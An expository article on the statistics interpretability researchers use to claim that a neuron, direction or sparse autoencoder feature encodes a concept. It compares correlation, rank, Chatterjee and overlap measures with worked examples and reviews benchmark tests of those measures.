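# Which dependence measures reliably show that a network component encodes a concept

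## What it means to say that a component encodes a concept

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and anyone with access to the network can record the numbers that pass between those steps. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work inside, compare these recordings with facts about the input. When part of a network behaves differently on inputs that involve a concept, such as French or a famous bridge, they often write that this part "encodes" or "represents" the concept. They usually support the claim with a statistic, such as a correlation, an overlap score, an estimate of mutual information, or the accuracy of a classifier. The same recordings can score high on one of these measures and close to zero on another, so choosing among them requires being clear about what "encodes" means.

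### What researchers record

A neuron is the smallest working part of a network. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. A language model is a network that predicts text. It processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron produces a new activation at every token.

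Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes their design as a shared channel. At every token position, a long vector of numbers called the residual stream passes through all the layers, and each layer adds its results to it. Attention heads mostly bring in information from other token positions. Multilayer perceptrons, whose neurons interpretability researchers usually study, transform each position separately.

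A *component* is any part of a network whose activity we can record, from one neuron to a whole layer. A *unit* is a component, such as a neuron, whose activity on each input is a single number. A layer of 4,000 neurons is not a unit because its activity is a list of 4,000 numbers, which some dependence measures cannot handle.

Networks often spread a concept over several neurons. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives a toy example in which the concept "dogs" contributes the vector [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" contributes [0.6, 1.8], so the sentence "dogs jump" produces their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. If each position in the vector is one neuron, the left-hand neuron rises for both concepts, and more for "dogs", so it is a poor gauge of "jump". But 0.3 times the left-hand number plus 2.0 times the right-hand one gives 0 for "dogs" and 3.78 for both "jump" and "dogs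 jump". Such a weighted sum measures activity along a *direction* in the space of activations, and because it gives one number per input, a direction is a unit too. Neurons that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts are called "polysemantic", and Barez and colleagues give them as the reason much of the field has moved from neurons to directions and other units.

A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions without a predefined list of concepts. It is an auxiliary network with an encoder, which turns a layer's activity into a much longer list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the original activity from that list. During training, a penalty (in the standard version, on the sum of the numbers) pushes most entries to zero. Each entry is called a *sparse autoencoder feature* and is active on only a few tokens. The best-known example responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When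 Templeton and colleagues amplified it in 2024, the network's output kept returning to the bridge. Researchers usually name a feature after training, by looking for what the inputs that activate it most have in common. This method does not show how often the feature is inactive when the concept is present.

### Concepts, labels and probes

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, even if no human has a word for it. Statistics require something more definite, so researchers give each input a *concept label*, usually 1 or 0, that records whether the concept is present. The *base rate* is the share of inputs labelled 1. Labelling takes judgement, because a token such as "bank" needs a different label in a sentence about a river than in one about a cashier. Labels can also track a related concept by accident. If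 the basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of photographs, the labels for "basketball" are also labels for "orange".

A researcher who has labeled inputs can train a *probe*, a classifier that predicts the label from a component's activity. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations and a constant. If the probe predicts well on inputs it was not trained on, the concept can be decoded from that component.

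The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of labels. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) describes a neuron's response to a concept as a distribution over a chosen population of inputs. Two programs with a `for` loop differ in length, nesting and variable names, and the neuron's activation differs with them. A handful of prompts from a template implicitly fixes all these properties, while passages from a corpus let them vary, but then nobody can describe the population. In both cases, a dependence score applies to a component, a label and a population of inputs together, and it can change when only the population does.

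### Carrying information, carrying it usably, and being used

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation into three levels.

In the most permissive sense, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. Showing this requires a statistical dependence that is not spurious. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are, and every layer of a network represents the network's input. One state can also represent many things at once. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and their activity is informative about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and texture. The dependence alone does not single out any of these as the content. This standard also does not allow for a state to be in error, because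 a "bridge" unit that also fires on pylons counts as carrying information about bridges-or-pylons.

Baker and colleagues' next level adds that the information should bear on the system's goals and come in a format that the rest of the system could use. Here the evidence is the success of a decoder that the researcher has restricted beforehand, most often to linear ones. The signals leaving the retina contain the information needed to tell a cat from a dog, but no simple decoder can get at it, and the later stages of vision do the reformatting. The restriction is an assumption about what the rest of the network can read, and a decoder that fails leaves open that the information is present in some other format. (*Usable information*, the reduction in uncertainty that a stated family of predictors can achieve, puts a number on this idea.)

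The most demanding level requires that the system use the state. When someone judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots, many of their neurons carry information about direction, but perhaps only some contribute to the judgement. To find out which, a researcher normally has to change a component's activity and see whether the output changes accordingly.

Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels; each suits some research and not other research. But people can think about representation at one level and publish at another. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, the team asked visitors to their poster to mark both. Some thought in terms of use but published evidence of usability, or thought in terms of usability but published evidence of information. Nobody did the reverse. The poll was informal and its audience small, but it fits a familiar pattern in which writers use "encodes"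 to mean more than their data support.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023), a philosopher's review of the evidence, sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must *coactivate* with instances of the concept, and it must have the concept's *functional role*, so that removing or manipulating the part removes or changes what the concept does in the model's predictions. For example, a part that represents addition is active whenever the network adds, and without it the network fails at sums it could do before. Freiesleben requires both conditions, and finds that the single units credited with concepts often coactivate with them only weakly and do not play their functional role. Barez and colleagues similarly define a feature as something both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it.

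Dependence measures bear on coactivation. As Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, the strength of coactivation can mean more than one thing. It can mean how well an observer could infer the concept from the activity, or how much of the variation in the activity the concept accounts for. An observer may be able to infer a concept perfectly from a whole layer even though the concept accounts for very little of the layer's variation, because the activity also varies with many other things. Pohl and colleagues add a test of invariance, which checks whether the activity still depends on anything else when the concept is held fixed. Their example is a neural response that seems to track the ripeness of apples. If the experimenter only uses a variety in which the ripe apples are red, a response to color will look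 like a response to ripeness, and no amount of data from that variety will separate the two.

### Independence, and an example with 10,000 tokens

Two variables X and Y are *independent* if, for every pair of values, the probability of seeing both is the product of their separate probabilities: P(X = x, Y = y) = P(X = x) · P(Y = y). Learning the value of one then gives you no information about the other. *Notes on the interpretation of dependence measures* (2020) stresses that, strictly speaking, two variables are either dependent or not. A *dependence measure* is a number for how far their joint distribution departs from independence, or for one aspect of that departure. There are many such measures.

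Suppose a concept is present on 100 of the 10,000 tokens in a text, a base rate of 1 percent. A unit is active on 160 tokens, and the concept is present on 80 of them.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Unit silent | 20 | 9,820 | 9,840 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

We can count a sparse autoencoder feature as "active" whenever it is above zero, but for an ordinary neuron we have to choose a threshold, and the table depends on that choice.

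If the unit and the concept were independent, the top left cell would hold about 10,000 × 0.016 × 0.01 = 1.6 tokens. It holds 80, so the two are clearly dependent. But accuracy, the share of tokens on which unit and label agree, does not distinguish this unit from a dead one that never fires. This unit detects 80 of the 100 cases of the concept, and its accuracy is (80 + 9,820) / 10,000 = 0.99. The dead unit agrees with the label on all 9,900 tokens without the concept, so its accuracy is also 0.99, even though its activity is constant and therefore independent of the concept.

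### What one can ask of a measure

Accuracy fails the most basic requirement for a dependence measure, which is that it be zero if and only if the variables are independent. This is one of seven properties that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi listed in 1959 and that *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) restates. The "if" part is easy to satisfy, but without the "only if" part, a score of zero could just mean that the variables are dependent in a way the measure can't detect.

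Definitions disagree about when a measure should equal 1. Rényi wanted a score of 1 whenever either variable is a function of the other. Schweizer and Wolff's later version, for continuous variables, reserves 1 for pairs in which each variable is a strictly increasing or decreasing function of the other. Móri and Székely's 2019 axioms, which appear in *An AUK-based index for measuring and testing the joint dependence* (2020), reserve it for pairs in which one variable is a shifted, rotated or uniformly stretched copy of the other. The difference matters for concept labels. Suppose a unit's activity takes many values and is above 3 exactly when the concept is present. This unit detects the concept perfectly, and it scores 1 under Rényi's rule because the label is a function of its activity. It must score below 1 under Móri and Székely's axioms, because its activity can't be recovered from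 the label.

The lists also differ on rescaling. Taking the logarithm of a positive activation doesn't change which tokens have the concept, so ideally it shouldn't change the score. A weaker requirement is that the score be invariant under strictly increasing or decreasing transformations. Rényi required invariance under every one-to-one transformation, including those that scramble the order of the values. *Copula Correlation* (2013) reports that his original axioms are too strong for practical measures, and that the only known measure satisfying all seven is his maximum correlation, which is the highest correlation one can reach by transforming both variables freely. *From Dependence to Causation* notes that computing it is NP-hard, so in practice one has to approximate it.

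Researchers who rank thousands of units also need scores that they can compare across units. Wilam observes that one neuron's activation may vary by tenths and another's by tens, so a rise of 0.5 is large for the first and negligible for the second. Dividing by each neuron's ordinary spread corrects for this. Unequal frequencies are harder to correct for. Wermuth (2025), in *Proper Correlation Coefficients for Nominal Random Variables*, tabulates Christians, Jews and Muslims in Germany, Poland and Czechia. About 99 percent of the Muslims and 95 percent of the Jews in the table live in Germany, and given the sizes of the groups the dependence could hardly be stronger. Yet Cramér's V, a standard score for such tables that runs from 0 to 1, is only 0.13, and the uncertainty coefficient is 0.05. Wermuth therefore requires that a measure be able to reach 1 whatever the frequencies are. Unequal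 frequencies also limit the unit in the example above. It is active on 160 tokens and the concept occurs on 100, so at least 60 of its active tokens must lack the concept.

All of this concerns true distributions, but in practice there is only a sample. *Estimator bias* is the gap between an estimate's average over repeated samples and the true value. In the example, the expected overlap under independence was 1.6 tokens. Because a count is a whole number, no sample with these totals can show exact independence, so a measure that cannot be negative will always come out above zero, even when the true value is zero. Pohl and colleagues warn that sorting continuous activations into bins, a common step in estimating mutual information, introduces other biases. Corrections exist, but *Notes on the interpretation of dependence measures* finds that the bias-corrected estimators of distance covariance,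 a measure built from distances between pairs of observations, vary much more from sample to sample.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a dependence that exists. For rare concepts, it depends less on the total number of tokens than on how many of them contain the concept. If a concept occurs in 1 percent of tokens, more than a third of random samples of 100 tokens will not contain it, and no measure can detect a dependence in those samples.

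## Pearson and rank correlation

Pearson's correlation coefficient, written r, is the most familiar dependence measure. To compute it, take each input, subtract the unit's average from its activation and the label's average from the label, and multiply the two differences. The average of these products is the covariance, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives

r = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X · σ_Y).

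Pearson's r lies between −1 and 1, and reaches either end only when all the points fall on a straight line. Stretching or shifting the activations does not change r, so it needs no correction for how much a neuron's activations usually vary.

For the unit in the table of 10,000 tokens, r is (80 × 9,820 − 80 × 20) / √(160 × 9,840 × 100 × 9,900), or 0.63. The dead unit had the same accuracy, but its standard deviation is zero, so its r is undefined. A unit with 160 active tokens that was active on all 100 tokens containing the concept would still have an r of only 0.79.

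### How the base rate enters

Let p be the base rate, q = 1 − p, and Δ the gap between the unit's average activation with and without the concept, measured in standard deviations within a class. In these units the covariance is pqΔ and the label's standard deviation is √(pq). The variance of the activity is 1, from the spread within the classes, plus pqΔ², from the gap between them. Therefore

r = Δ√(pq) / √(1 + Δ²pq).

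| Base rate | r when Δ = 1 | r when Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The classes are equally well separated all the way down each column. If the activations in each class follow a bell curve and Δ is 3, a random input with the concept scores above a random input without it 98 percent of the time, whatever the base rate. (This probability is called the AUC.)

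In *When Effect Sizes Disagree* (2006), McGrath and Meyer warned psychologists about the same effect. A gap of 0.8 standard deviations, which their field calls large, gives an r of 0.37 at a base rate of 50 percent and 0.11 at 2 percent. They don't regard this as a defect, because a rare condition is harder to pick out. For example, suppose we flag every token above the midpoint between the class averages when Δ is 3. We catch 93 percent of the tokens with the concept and wrongly flag 7 percent of the others. At a base rate of 50 percent, 93 percent of the flags are correct, but at 1 percent, 10,000 tokens produce about 93 correct flags and 660 false ones.

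So r depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the unit. For one concept on one set of inputs, ranking units by r gives the same order as ranking them by Δ, but across concepts the order can change. A unit with Δ = 1 for a concept on half the tokens has a higher r than a unit with Δ = 3 for a concept on 1 percent of them, so naming a neuron after its best-correlated concept tends to favor common concepts. Balancing the sample so that half the tokens have the concept also raises r, from 0.63 to 0.81 for the unit in our table, even if its detection and false-positive rates stay the same.

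That change is milder than the one in the right-hand column above, because the unit's activity varies much more when the concept is present than when it is absent. McGrath and Meyer note that converting between the gap and r is exact only if the two spreads are equal. When the spreads differ, as they usually do for sparse units, the pooled spread also depends on the base rate, and so does Δ.

The effect also appears in real data. Babchishin and Helmus (2015), in *The influence of base rates on correlations*, correlated 109 yes-or-no items from the files of 60,415 Canadian offenders with an officer's overall rating of each person's risk. The further an item's base rate was from 50 percent, the smaller its correlation; the association between the two was −0.81. Most of this trend probably comes from the correlation formula, because AUC, computed on the same items, was much less affected. Some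 of it may arise because rare items really are less relevant to risk.

A perfect detector can also have a low r. Suppose a neuron's activations are normally distributed over all tokens, and the concept is present on exactly the top 1 percent. A threshold separates the classes without error, but r is only 0.27 because most of the neuron's variation is among tokens without the concept.

### Dependence with a correlation of zero

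With a 0/1 label, r is zero exactly when the average activation is the same with and without the concept. (If that holds for every unit in a layer, it also rules out detecting the concept with a linear probe on that layer.) The two distributions can otherwise differ in any way. Suppose activity along a direction is +2 on past-tense verbs, −2 on future-tense verbs and 0 on present-tense ones, and past and future are equally common. The concept "not in the present tense" has an r of zero with this direction because it changes the spread of the activity but not the mean, yet the absolute value of the activity identifies the concept perfectly.

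Pearson's r can also be zero when a graded concept fully determines a unit's activity. For example, if sentiment x is spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the unit's activity is 1 − x², the unit is most active on neutral text and r is zero.

Some concepts in language models do seem to activate a neuron in the middle of its range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) recorded a Llama model's activations on news articles and found that a neuron's activations for a given concept form roughly a bell curve, with different concepts occupying different parts of the neuron's range. These curves overlap little in the most relevant neurons. If a neuron's activation averages 1, 2 and 3 on three equally common topics, with little spread around each, the topic at 2 has an r of zero because the other two together also average 2. The topics at 1 and 3 have strong correlations.

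In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested whether this matters and concluded that correlation was adequate. They trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights. To find matching neurons, they correlated every unit in a layer of one network with every unit in the same layer of another, over a standard set of validation images. They repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other and so also detects curved relationships. In the first layer, seven of the eight best-matched pairs stayed the same.

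That conclusion was reasonable for their purpose but doesn't carry over well to concept labels. The best pairs had correlations near 1, where the measures can't differ much, and each pair consisted of two units of the same kind. A unit and a rare 0/1 label differ much more in their distributions.

### What the sign adds

A negative r means the unit is less active, on average, when the concept is present. Researchers who look only at a unit's most activating inputs will miss this, since the concept is absent from those inputs.

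Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define an *encoded absence* causally, saying that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron can have a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept, plus positive input from some other source. It is then active when the other source is on and the concept is missing. In one image classifier, channels that responded to a dog breed were often suppressed by features of similar breeds.

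To test for suppression, the team took the 100 images that most activated each channel near the end of a network and pasted a small patch into a corner. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one. The average fell to 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated the channel least. The results were similar in a ResNet-50 (0.18, 0.16 and 0.03), but the effect was weaker in a vision transformer.

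Statistical association alone was a poor guide to these effects. An earlier method includes "not" a concept in a neuron's description when the image regions where the neuron is active don't overlap that concept. Patches showing those concepts lowered VGG19's activations hardly more than random patches did (2.51 versus 2.53). A negative r has the same weakness. A dog neuron will correlate negatively with "car" if photographs of cars seldom contain dogs, whether or not a car would suppress the neuron. A negative r therefore suggests which concepts to test, but showing suppression requires an experiment that inserts them.

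Encoded absences are easy to miss for two reasons. Many networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Hesse and colleagues point out that after this step, a concept that suppresses a neuron looks the same as one that merely fails to activate it, so it is better to record the values before ReLU is applied. Sparsity also limits how negative r can get. If the unit in our table were never active on a token with the concept, its r would be −0.013, which is hard to tell from zero.

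### Spearman's correlation and ties at zero

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's r computed on ranks. The smallest activation becomes 1, the next smallest 2, and so on, and the other variable is ranked the same way. Any transformation that keeps the order of the activations leaves the result unchanged. The correlation is 1 for any relationship that always rises, however curved, and a few huge activations cannot dominate it. It can still be zero for the U-shaped and middle-range responses described above.

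With a 0/1 label and no tied activations, Spearman's rank correlation equals √(3pq) × (2·AUC − 1) in large samples, where p is the concept's base rate and q = 1 − p. A perfect detector has a correlation of 0.87 at a base rate of 50 percent and 0.17 at 1 percent. The second value is low because ranking spreads the 99 percent of tokens without the concept evenly over almost the whole scale, so differences among them make up most of the variation in ranks.

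Sparse units have the opposite problem, because most of their activations are exactly zero. Tied values usually get their average rank. In our example, the 9,840 tokens with zero activation all get rank 4,920.5, and the 160 active ones get ranks from 9,841 to 10,000. Going from zero to the weakest activation therefore raises the rank by about 4,900, while going from the weakest activation to the strongest raises it by at most 159. As a result, Spearman's correlation mostly reflects whether the unit is active and barely reflects how strongly.

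In one version of the unit, A, the 80 active tokens with the concept have an activation of 10 and the 80 without it have 0.5. In another version, B, these values are swapped. Version A is clearly the better detector of the concept. Pearson's r is 0.89 for A and 0.04 for B, but Spearman's correlation is nearly the same for both, at 0.63 for A and 0.62 for B.

Breaking the ties at random is worse, because the silent tokens then get arbitrary ranks from 1 to 9,840 and Spearman's correlation for the unit falls from 0.63 to about 0.14. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found Pearson among the best measures and Spearman among the worst. They attribute Spearman's poor results to the many inputs that neither activate the unit nor contain the concept. Their definition ranks values from 1 (smallest) to n (largest) without specifying how to rank ties, so some of the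 gap between the two measures may come from how they handled ties.

Statisticians have the same problem with rainfall and insurance claims data, which are also mostly zeros. Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data*, study a version of Spearman's correlation that isn't rescaled for ties. They prove that it can't exceed 1 − max(p₁³, p₂³), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of zeros in the two variables. If both variables are zero on 99 percent of inputs, a perfect match scores 0.03. Pearson's r on averaged ranks includes the rescaling, so this limit doesn't apply to it. Readers therefore need to know which version was used to interpret a Spearman score on sparse data.

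### Chatterjee's coefficient

Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, published in a journal in 2021, proposed a rank measure that also works for relationships that rise and fall. Sort the inputs by X, let rᵢ be the rank of the i-th input's Y value, and add up the jumps in rank between neighbors. Without ties, the coefficient is

ξ = 1 − 3 Σ|rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ| / (n² − 1).

If Y is a smooth function of X, inputs with similar X have similar Y, so the jumps are small and ξ is close to 1. If the two are independent, the jumps are as large as in a random ordering and ξ is close to 0. As the sample grows, ξ converges to a value that is 0 only if X and Y are independent and 1 only if Y is a function of X.

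A 0/1 label makes the calculation very simple. As *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020) derives, one sorts the inputs by activity and counts the number S of times the label switches. With N₁ inputs that have the concept and N₀ that do not,

ξ = 1 − nS / (2N₀N₁).

If 100 of 10,000 tokens have the concept, a random ordering gives about 198 switches and a ξ of about 0. If those 100 tokens have the highest activations, there is one switch and ξ is 0.995. If they form a block in the middle of the activation range, there are two switches and ξ is 0.99, so ξ is close to its maximum in a case that both Pearson and Spearman miss.

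As the sample grows, ξ approaches the share of the label's variance that the activity accounts for, so it is comparable to r², not r. For the on-or-off unit in our table, ξ is 0.39, the square of its r of 0.63. Versions A and B both score about 0.8 because a rule based on activity can pick out the same 80 tokens in each. ξ also depends on the base rate, and the on-or-off unit would score 0.65 on balanced data.

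Chatterjee intended ξ to change when X and Y are swapped. In his example, Francis Galton's 1875 data on sweet peas, ξ is 0.11 for predicting the daughter plant's pea size from the mother's and 0.92 for predicting the mother's from the daughter's. The second value is high because each recorded daughter size occurs with only one mother size, probably as a result of how the data were recorded. For a neuron, sorting by activity measures how well the activity reveals the concept, and sorting by label measures how far the concept determines the activity. These are Pohl and colleagues' two meanings of coactivation. If the activity is continuous and the concept is present exactly when the activity exceeds some threshold, ξ is 1 from activity to label but only 2p(1 − p) from label to activity, where p is the concept's base rate. At a base rate of 1 percent, that is 0.02.

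*The exact region and an inequality between Chatterjee's and Spearman's rank correlations* (2025) gives the range of values Spearman's correlation can take at each value of Chatterjee's correlation, ξ, for continuous variables. When ξ is 1, Spearman's correlation can be anything from −1 to 1. The range narrows as ξ falls, and when ξ is 0, Spearman's correlation must also be 0.

The main drawback of ξ is its low statistical power. Suppose an on-or-off unit has an r of 0.05 with a label over 10,000 tokens. By chance alone, r and ξ would each vary with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The r of 0.05 is five standard deviations from zero and easy to detect. The corresponding ξ is about 0.0025, which is a quarter of a standard deviation from zero and would be indistinguishable from chance.

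Shi, Drton and Han (2020), in *On the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation*, proved a general version of this. When dependence weakens in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows, the ξ test detects it no more often than it raises false alarms. Three older rank tests, including one that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948, can still detect such dependence. In simulations with 500 pairs of weakly correlated, normally distributed variables, the ξ test detected the dependence 10 percent of the time and the older tests about 95 percent. On W-shaped and wavelike relationships, the ξ test detected dependence slightly more often than the older tests with 500 pairs, but less often with 1,000.

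*Measures of independence and functional dependence* (2022) extends the negative result to most kinds of weak dependence. *On boosting the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2021) puts the weakest dependence that the original test can detect at around n^(−1/4), compared with the usual n^(−1/2). Detecting a dependence half as strong therefore takes sixteen times as much data instead of four times as much. The same paper revises the coefficient to compare each input with more of its neighbors, which brings the test close to the usual rate. *A Modified Dependence Measure Related to Chatterjee's Rank Correlation* (Yin, 2026) proposes a variant that keeps the false-alarm rate closer to its intended level in simulations.

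Chatterjee had already observed that his coefficient has low power on smooth relationships, and argued that it is mainly for measuring the strength of a relationship. His test is also fast, taking about a hundredth of a second on 10,000 points, while a test with distance correlation took 89 seconds. Shi and colleagues reply that the older rank tests can be just as fast, but for two of the three this is true only without ties, and a 0/1 label consists almost entirely of ties. ξ is therefore a fast way to screen thousands of units for strong responses of any shape. A ξ near zero is weak evidence that a unit is unrelated to a concept, and Pearson's r is more sensitive to faint trends in one direction.

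## Overlap scores and tests on neurons with known concepts

Correlation depends on how active a unit is on every input. Many interpretability papers use simpler overlap scores. They set a threshold above which a unit counts as active, then measure how much its active inputs overlap with the inputs that contain the concept. The table of 10,000 tokens is enough to compute these scores.

### Counting the shared inputs

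*Precision* is the share of a unit's active inputs that contain the concept. *Recall* is the share of the inputs containing the concept on which the unit is active. Our example unit has a precision of 80/160 = 0.50 and a recall of 80/100 = 0.80. Each is easy to push to 1 on its own. A unit that fires on a single token, correctly, has perfect precision, and a unit that is always active has perfect recall. Researchers therefore combine the two. *F1* is their harmonic mean, which works out as twice the shared inputs divided by the active inputs plus the inputs with the concept:

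F1 = 2 × 80 / (160 + 100) = 0.62.

*Intersection over union* (IoU) divides the shared inputs by all the inputs that activate the unit, contain the concept, or both:

IoU = 80 / (80 + 80 + 20) = 0.44.

F1 equals 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always rank units in the same order, though F1 gives the more flattering number.

Neither formula includes the 9,820 tokens where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent, so the dead unit has an F1 of 0 despite its accuracy of 0.99. This also means that neither score is a dependence measure in Rényi's sense, because independent variables don't score zero. With the totals in our table, the chance overlap of 1.6 tokens gives an F1 of only 0.01. But if a concept is present on half the inputs, a unit that is always active has an F1 of 0.67, and at a base rate of 90 percent it has 0.95. Our unit's 0.62 is therefore far above chance at a base rate of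 1 percent, but at 50 percent it would be worse than the score of an always-active unit. Balancing the data would raise our unit's F1 to 0.88 without changing its detection or false-positive rates. An F1 of exactly zero means the unit is never active on the concept, which is strong negative dependence if the concept is common and the unit is often active.

### Scores that need no threshold

Two scores use every possible threshold, so there is no need to choose one. The first is the AUC, which counts a tie between an input with the concept and an input without it as half. For an on-or-off unit, the AUC is the average of the recall and the share of concept-free inputs on which the unit is off. Our unit's AUC is (0.80 + 0.992) / 2, or 0.90.

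The other is the *area under the precision–recall curve*. One lowers the threshold from the highest activation, computes precision and recall at each step, and averages the precision over the whole range of recall. An uninformative unit has an area about equal to the concept's base rate. Our unit has a precision of 0.50 over the first 80 percent of the concept's tokens and 0.01 over the rest, so its area is 0.40.

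The two scores can differ sharply. Versions A and B of the unit, from the discussion of Spearman's correlation, are active on the same 160 tokens, but A is most active on the 80 with the concept and B on the 80 without it. Their AUCs are 0.90 and 0.89, but their areas under the precision–recall curve are 0.80 and 0.40. The 80 false alarms are less than 1 percent of the concept-free tokens, so ranking them above or below the 80 tokens with the concept hardly changes the AUC, even though all of A's 80 highest activations are on tokens with the concept and none of B's are.

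### Deleting and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues asked which of these scores are reliable for judging a proposed description of a unit. Their motivating example has six images, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that is active on the first three. The right description is "pet". "Animal" is too broad but has a precision of 1, because all the active images show animals. "Dog" is too narrow but has a recall of 1, because the unit is active on every dog. IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

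The paper treats the description as a prediction of the unit's activity, so its terms differ from those used when the unit is evaluated as a detector of the concept. Its "recall" is the share of active inputs that carry the concept, which is the detector's precision. Its "precision" is the detector's recall, its "inverse AUC" is the ordinary AUC, and its "AUPRC" is the area under a precision–recall curve with the roles of unit and label swapped. Below, *recall* and *precision* have their detector meanings.

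In the most common human study, raters see a unit's most activating inputs and judge whether the description fits. This measures only precision, so a description that is far too broad can get a perfect score.

The two tests turn the pets example into a procedure:

1. Take a unit and its best-fitting concept label, and compute the score, rescaled so that it runs from 0 to 1.
2. For the *missing-labels test*, change each 1 in the label to 0 with a probability of one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow.
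3. For the *extra-labels test*, change randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s, which imitates a description that is too broad.
4. Recompute the score after each change and record whether it fell by more than 0.001.

A measure passes if the score falls for more than 90 percent of units in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units in eight settings, including image classifiers, a bird-recognition model and the output neurons of two GPT-2 language models. They also simulated units that match a concept perfectly, with base rates from 50 percent down to 0.01 percent. Five of the 18 measures passed: Pearson's r, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the swapped precision–recall area.

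| Measure | Name in the paper | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Score on known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine | 99% | 99% | 0.867 |
| Precision–recall area, roles swapped | AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.841 |
| F1 | F1-score | 94% | 100% | 0.814 |
| IoU | IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.814 |
| Recall | Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.804 |
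| AUC | Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | 0.757 |
| Precision–recall area | Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | 0.690 |
| Precision | Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.672 |
| Spearman's correlation | Spearman | 64% | 49% | 0.085 |

The percentages are averages over the real units, and the last column comes from a separate experiment, described below. The ordinary precision–recall area does well on real units but failed on ideal ones when the concept was present on half the inputs. In that case, doubling the labels marks the concept as present on nearly every input, so almost any ranking has high precision.

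The passing measures did not reach 90 percent in every setting. On the output neurons of a network that classifies scenes, deleting labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57 percent of units, and the swapped precision–recall area for 84 percent. The choice of threshold may explain this. Suppose a concept is present on 100 tokens and the threshold is so high that the unit counts as active on only two of them. Its F1 is 4/102, or 0.039. Deleting half the labels lowers it to about 2/52, or 0.038, which is too small a drop to count.

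Random deletions may not closely imitate how descriptions really go wrong, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an image classifier with real categories from the WordNet dictionary, replacing a concept with its largest subclass or its smallest superclass. The same five measures stayed above 90 percent.

### Why rare concepts defeat AUC and Spearman

Suppose an ideal unit is active on exactly the 100 tokens, out of 10,000, that contain a concept. If half of the concept's labels are deleted, 50 of the unit's active tokens become false positives, so its precision drops to 0.5 and its F1 to 0.67. But the AUC falls only from 1 to 0.9975, because those 50 are just half a percent of the 9,950 tokens now labeled as lacking the concept. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, it falls by 0.00025, which is below the tests' cutoff. For rare concepts, the AUC therefore barely separates a correct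 description from one that misses half the cases. The AUC fell for every unit on the bird models, whose concepts are each present in at least 5 percent of the images, but for only 21 percent of units on an ImageNet classifier, where each class makes up 0.1 percent of the images.

Spearman's correlation has the same problem because, without ties, it is a rescaled AUC whose maximum shrinks as the concept gets rarer. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, that maximum is 0.05, so a worse description can score only slightly lower.

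### Neurons whose concept is known

The other experiment used neurons whose correct concept the researchers knew in advance, such as the output neuron that a classifier uses for "goldfish". Oikarinen and colleagues scored more than a million pairs of neuron and concept, most of them wrong, and checked whether each measure ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. They summarized each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one and close to 0 for random guessing. The last column of the table shows the averages over ten settings.

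Pearson's r came first, with an average rank of 1.6 out of 17, and cosine similarity came second. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that F1 and IoU rank lower because a threshold discards information and no single threshold suits all neurons. However, Pearson came second to the swapped precision–recall area in three image settings whose labels came from SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. On one of the bird models, the AUC narrowly beat Pearson, 0.896 to 0.888.

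Cosine similarity is Pearson's r without subtracting the averages, and its high ranking is fragile. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in a bird model, cosine similarity's score fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the scores of all other measures stayed the same. Adding a constant doesn't matter functionally because the next layer can absorb it, so Pearson is the safer choice.

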